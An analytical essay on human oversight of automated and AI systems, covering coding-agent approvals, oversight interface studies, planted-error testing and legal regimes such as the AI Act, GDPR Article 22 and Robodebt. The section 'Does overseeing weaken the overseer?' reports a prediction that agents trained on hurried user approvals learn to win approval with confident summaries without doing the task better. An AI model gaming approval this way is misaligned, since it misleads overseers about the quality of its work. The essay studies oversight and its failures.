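Interviews with software developers support the same conclusion. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble fixing even simple problems in it. People can lose situation awareness in this way even when their programming skills are intact.

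Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That may be so, but people can also reject a plan because they would have liked a different one, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would spot a dangerous plan. If developers rely on the plan to predict the agent's later actions, reading it carefully protects them only as long as the agent follows it.

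### Does overseeing weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* in August 2026, argue that the work of overseeing an agent wears down the abilities it requires. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The user of an agent has two jobs, getting something done and checking how the agent does it.
2. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so people fall back on quick habits such as trusting fluent text.
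3. Because the agent does the work, users get less practice at it and understand less of what they approve.
4. Companies use approvals to judge and train their agents. When tired users approve without looking, the training rewards whatever made approval easy, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.

The last step goes beyond Bainbridge's irony, in which operators lost practice but the machine didn't change in response. An agent trained on approvals could get better at winning approval without getting better at the task, even if no developer intended this.

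One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is still unfolding. This difference shows that adapting is harder, but not that people will fail to do it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They answer that people seldom read explanations closely and that explanations can lead people to trust a system too much.

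The evidence is uneven across the four steps. The test of dangerous commands supports the second step, at least within a session. For the third, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays, and on developers' accounts of their experience. None of this measures the same overseers before and after months of supervising agents. The Norwegian researchers made that kind of comparison for colonoscopy and found no clear loss. The fourth step is a prediction, which a company could test by comparing its users' approvals with careful independent reviews of the same actions.

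### From approving to monitoring

Users who stop approving every step may be using their time well. If one command in 2,000 is dangerous and a user stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the user has to check about 14,700 commands to stop one. At five seconds per command, that takes about 20 hours.

Anthropic's data on Claude Code from before the change of default suggest that many users had reached a similar conclusion. New users let the agent proceed without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that these interruptions tend to come when a task is complex or something looks unusual. Experienced users seem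 to have kept watching the agent after they moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

Part of the shift may be unrelated to trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, notes that the product required manual approval unless users changed the setting, so some may only have discovered a setting they already wanted. Interruptions may also have risen without users objecting more often, because users who stop approving each step can no longer stop the agent by refusing and have to interrupt it instead. The people with 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it.

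The data also don't show whether the interruptions came in time. A user who switches to monitoring can correct a badly written function a minute later but can't undo the deletion of a database, so they still need a classifier or a fixed limit to block irreversible actions.

### Redesigning the overseer's job

Some researchers have tried to make oversight easier to do well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. They gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most participants regraded the answers themselves and compared the results, which they found frustrating and impossible to finish.

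Afterwards they proposed checking only some of the answers, such as those with full marks or none, those just below the pass mark, and those where the AI was least confident. They also sketched interfaces with reminders to take a break, and with a button to change a grade but none to accept it, so that nobody would feel obliged to judge every answer. The workshops didn't test whether these ideas help people find more errors. Regrading everything uses up the time that the AI was supposed to save, but it's the only approach in which the grader forms an independent judgement and stays in practice.

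A later study by some of the same researchers, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, applied several such ideas. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors found this repetitive, "like a chore" in one tutor's words, and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

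In week 9 the researchers changed the interface. Tutors most liked a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They could also save conversations for later, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written. Most tutors then rated their sense of competence higher, but they still doubted that their work made a difference. The new interface couldn't resolve that doubt because the assistant didn't regularly change in response to their comments.

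Tutors sometimes criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another, and they asked for a common standard. Someone running the course had to decide how much help the assistant should give before anyone could judge whether a tutor had caught an error.

The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. The study measured how they experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. A more interesting job may keep people attentive for longer, but the study can't show that it did. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which carries a risk because their judgement of the assistant becomes less independent as they learn from it.

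### Rotation, practice and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies adopt many further measures, including compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, and regular work without AI. They don't report trials showing that any of these measures keeps the people who oversee agents competent.

The colonoscopy studies provide some evidence about practice without AI. After the software was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than any employer is likely to schedule for practice. If their drop in detection was real and the software caused it, regular unaided work didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors also divided their time between rooms with and without the software, and their performance didn't decline. Neither study compared doctors who alternated with doctors who always used AI, so alternating could still help.

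Another proposal is to plant errors: an employer adds known mistakes to the system's output and counts how many the reviewer catches. This would at least show whether the reviewer is still paying attention. In the earlier example, a reviewer who approves 200 outputs a day from a system that is wrong once in 2,000 sees about two real errors in a month of 20 working days, too few to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. One planted error per 100 outputs would add 40 a month, enough to notice if the share caught fell from 80% to 40%. It might also keep the reviewer alert by making errors less rare. The employer would have to make sure that no planted error took effect, and that reviewers didn't learn to recognise the planted errors while missing the real ones.

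Employers could also track review times, which would have quickly exposed the 1.2-second insurance denials. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adjust to whatever an employer measures. A reviewer who knows they are being timed can leave each case open for a minute without reading it.

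## Legal and ethical analyses: reasons for a human that do not rest on accuracy

Suppose a welfare office tests its reviewers by planting errors in its software's output and rechecking their overrides, and finds that the software would make fewer mistakes without them. If accuracy were all that mattered, the office should remove the reviewers. Legal and ethical writers argue that people are still needed to choose which kind of error to risk, hear the people affected, give them reasons and answer for the result. These tasks require a person somewhere in the process, but they may not require one in every decision, because people could also set the rules beforehand and hear appeals afterwards.

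### Choosing which error to risk

The estimates in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues imply that judges prevented roughly one case of misconduct for every 11 or 12 people they detained. Someone has to judge whether preventing that misconduct justifies the detentions, however good the algorithm is.

A legislature could make that judgement once, in public, for every defendant. One drawback of leaving it to individual judges, however wise, is that people who pose the same risk face different standards. In the bail study, whether a defendant went home depended partly on which judge was on duty.

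In medicine, the same patient usually bears the harm from both misses and false alarms, and patients weigh the two differently. The threshold of 0.20 for head scans assumed that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. A patient who dreads unnecessary surgery might consider them equally bad, which raises the threshold to 0.50. At a probability of 0.30, the right choice therefore depends on the patient's preference, and someone has to ask about it. A signature from someone who hasn't asked adds nothing in this respect, and the radiologist who signs the report often never meets the patient.

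### Hearing the person affected

From 2016 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated system called Robodebt to find supposed benefit overpayments. It compared tax records with the income people had reported. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year, which the system spread evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, the earnings come to A$500 a fortnight. The system therefore counts A$6,500 as hidden income over the 13 fortnights on benefits, an error that one phone call would have cleared up.

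According to the EDPS, Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The averaging rule was also wrong, so one official who rejected it at the start could have prevented more wrong debts than careful review of the notices.

Appeals help only the people who make them. Suppose an office stops 10,000 payments a year, 500 of them wrongly. If one in five of the people wrongly affected appeals, and nine in ten of those appeals succeed, 90 people get their money back and 410 don't. The office could instead write to each person before stopping their payment and have staff read the replies. Staff would then review disputed cases in time to prevent mistakes, without having to review all 10,000.

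A hearing can also matter when it doesn't change the result, because listening to someone is a way of taking them seriously. It isn't clear that software can replace the human listener. But the listener must have the power to change the decision, or the hearing is only a formality.

### Giving reasons

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation given to the customer must enable them to understand and challenge the decision. The IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, adds that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which personal data it used.

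The court ruled that handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but that explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough. Software can produce such an explanation without a person's help, for example "with one fewer missed payment, you would have passed."

Adding a person can make the reasons worse. A clerk who approved a low score without studying it may give the customer a sensible explanation that had no part in the result. A simple points system, like the one in the bail study, can show exactly which facts raised the score. Reliable reasons are harder to get from a large neural network, which is a reason to use a simpler model where people need explanations, rather than to have a person sign off on the network's output. The customer may also want to know why missed payments should count at all, which only the people who chose the rule can answer.

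### Who takes the blame

Software can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a person seems to be needed to answer for its decisions, though not necessarily the person at the screen. A hospital can be liable for its software as it is for its scanners, and a named manager can answer for the software's decision threshold.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns against holding the person at the screen responsible by default. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its maker, despite having had little control. Elish discusses the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to take over suddenly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) quotes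 Elish's view that jumping into an emergency at the last minute is something people "do not do well".

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, became the first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian. Its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The US transport safety board found that the distraction prevented the driver from acting in time and that Uber's design did too little to ensure that the driver was supervising the car. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

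The driver had a working brake and chose to watch a show, so some of the blame was fair. Elish's argument doesn't depend on the operator being innocent. A company that gives someone a job people are known to do badly, such as watching an uneventful road for hours, shares responsibility when that person does it badly.

Human decision-makers can also shift blame onto the algorithm, as Albright's bail study suggests. If a judge can blame the algorithm and the vendor can blame the judge, nobody accepts responsibility for the harm to the victim. To prevent this, a court or hospital would have to record who chose the system, who set its threshold and who decided how long each review could take.

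### Decisions without appeal

The case for involving a person in every decision is strongest when a mistake can't be corrected, as when a weapon kills the wrong person. Wilson and colleagues cite Eggert's analysis of "meaningful human control" over lethal systems, which finds problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility. The dignity problem has the least to do with accuracy. On one version of that argument, nobody should be killed unless another person has considered their case and decided it. A more accurate weapon or a rule written months earlier doesn't meet this objection, but neither does an officer who approves each target in a second or two.

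Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) describes China's account as being that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

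Both phrases are broad enough to include a general who sets a drone's limits in the morning and reads the results at night. The White House did put an earlier, narrower commitment in writing. After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, it announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

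The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text as amended to July 2026, lists what an overseer must be able to do. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for head CT software |
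|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it is unreliable after surgery, and notice a morning without flags |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score can make a scan look clean |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 0.30 can justify a flag |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Report a clean scan despite a flag |
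| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Return the queue to order of arrival |

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so having a radiologist only on the loop could satisfy it. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each verifier wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%, but the figure stays at 10% if the second follows the first. EU or national law can also waive the second check for police, border and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match could be especially harmful there.

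The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed discriminatory advice despite a warning.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For those products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

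One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, so developers still have none for effective human oversight.

The 2026 regulation also lets a developer keep selling an older model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the developer lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant cut-off date and the design doesn't change significantly. Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

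### Decisions that a score has already made

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, so a human must be involved by default. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

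The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Wilson and colleagues expect most uses of AI to fall outside it because a human takes some part, which leaves the people affected with little information about how the decision was made.

The CJEU closed part of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. If the lender's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number, and the lender could say that a person had decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern about "a risk of circumventing" Article 22 and its observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

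The court didn't say how strong the score's influence must be, and the refusal rate alone is an imperfect measure of it. A loan officer who studied every file and agreed with an accurate score would produce the same rate as one who looked only at the score. To tell the two officers apart, a bank would have to record each officer's provisional decision before showing the score.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says they would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi expects automation to become the default in employment and credit as a result. That is a campaign group's prediction, but the looser test of necessity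 would clearly give companies more freedom to automate decisions.

The Council, which represents the member states, seemed to have removed the change from an early draft of its position, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the Council had agreed its final position but Parliament had not. Until the two agree on a text, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

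### Reserving denials for clinicians

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The act doesn't reserve approvals for clinicians in the same way.

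Legislators required a person only for denials because a wrong denial can harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. Appeals alone wouldn't offer the same protection, because a patient who needs treatment this week gains little from winning an appeal in three months.

The list of things to consider matters more than the signature, because doctors also signed the Cigna denials, reportedly after spending 1.2 seconds on each. If an insurer denied claims for medical necessity at that speed today, its own time records would be strong evidence of a breach. But Cigna says its software checks codes, and an insurer could argue that a denial over mismatched codes isn't a judgement of medical necessity. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

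### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow the use of a questionable algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
2. The condition assumes that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green calls this an "uninterrogated assumption", in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote.
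3. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't.
4. The policy therefore makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, and lets the agency blame the overseer when it causes harm.

The third step of Green's argument is too strong as a general claim. The child-welfare workers noticed wrong scores, and the Moscow radiologists rejected nearly all of their software's false alarms. But the argument needs only the weaker premise that an agency hasn't checked whether its own staff can find the errors that matter. Nobody seems to have checked this in most of the deployed systems for which records exist.

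The fourth step is harder to test because it is a claim about how agencies behave, and nobody can observe whether an agency would have rejected the algorithm if it couldn't promise oversight. The EDPS describes one case consistent with it. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes made unsafe suggestions. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch them, but many oncologists lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system. One case can't establish a pattern, but it shows how providers can rely on a human check instead of fixing the product.

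A flawed algorithm with a weak human check is often better than the same algorithm with none, but an agency could also choose not to use the algorithm at all. Green proposes to challenge the decision to use it. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review and approval. People would then exercise more of their control before the first case arrives, by deciding whether and how the algorithm is used.

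### Conditions for real oversight

The EDPS accepts much of Green's criticism but wants to repair oversight. It adopts Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer, which include a working way to intervene and the right intentions, and makes the employer responsible for providing them. It says employers should offer stable contracts and fair wages, allow enough time for each review, and make sure that nobody fears punishment for overriding the system.

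Poland's job centres show why the employer's role matters. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so advisers in those offices could get into trouble for using a power they formally had.

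The EDPS also proposes a presumption of automation. If operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it decided alone, and design its safeguards accordingly. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decisions about suspects but frequently followed the tool. Under this presumption, the police would have to show that officers were exercising their own judgement, and the officers' presence would not be enough to prove it. The EDPS states that its document is not a legal interpretation, so no court has to apply the presumption.

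An inspector could check many of these conditions from contracts, schedules and override logs, but meeting them would not show that overseers catch errors. The EDPS defines effective oversight by its positive impact on outcomes, which no statute or judgment can establish. Lawyers can determine what a hospital owes its patients, including a hearing or an explanation, even if neither makes its decisions more accurate. The hospital would still have to count detected bleeds to learn whether a radiologist with the required time, training and authority finds more than the software alone.
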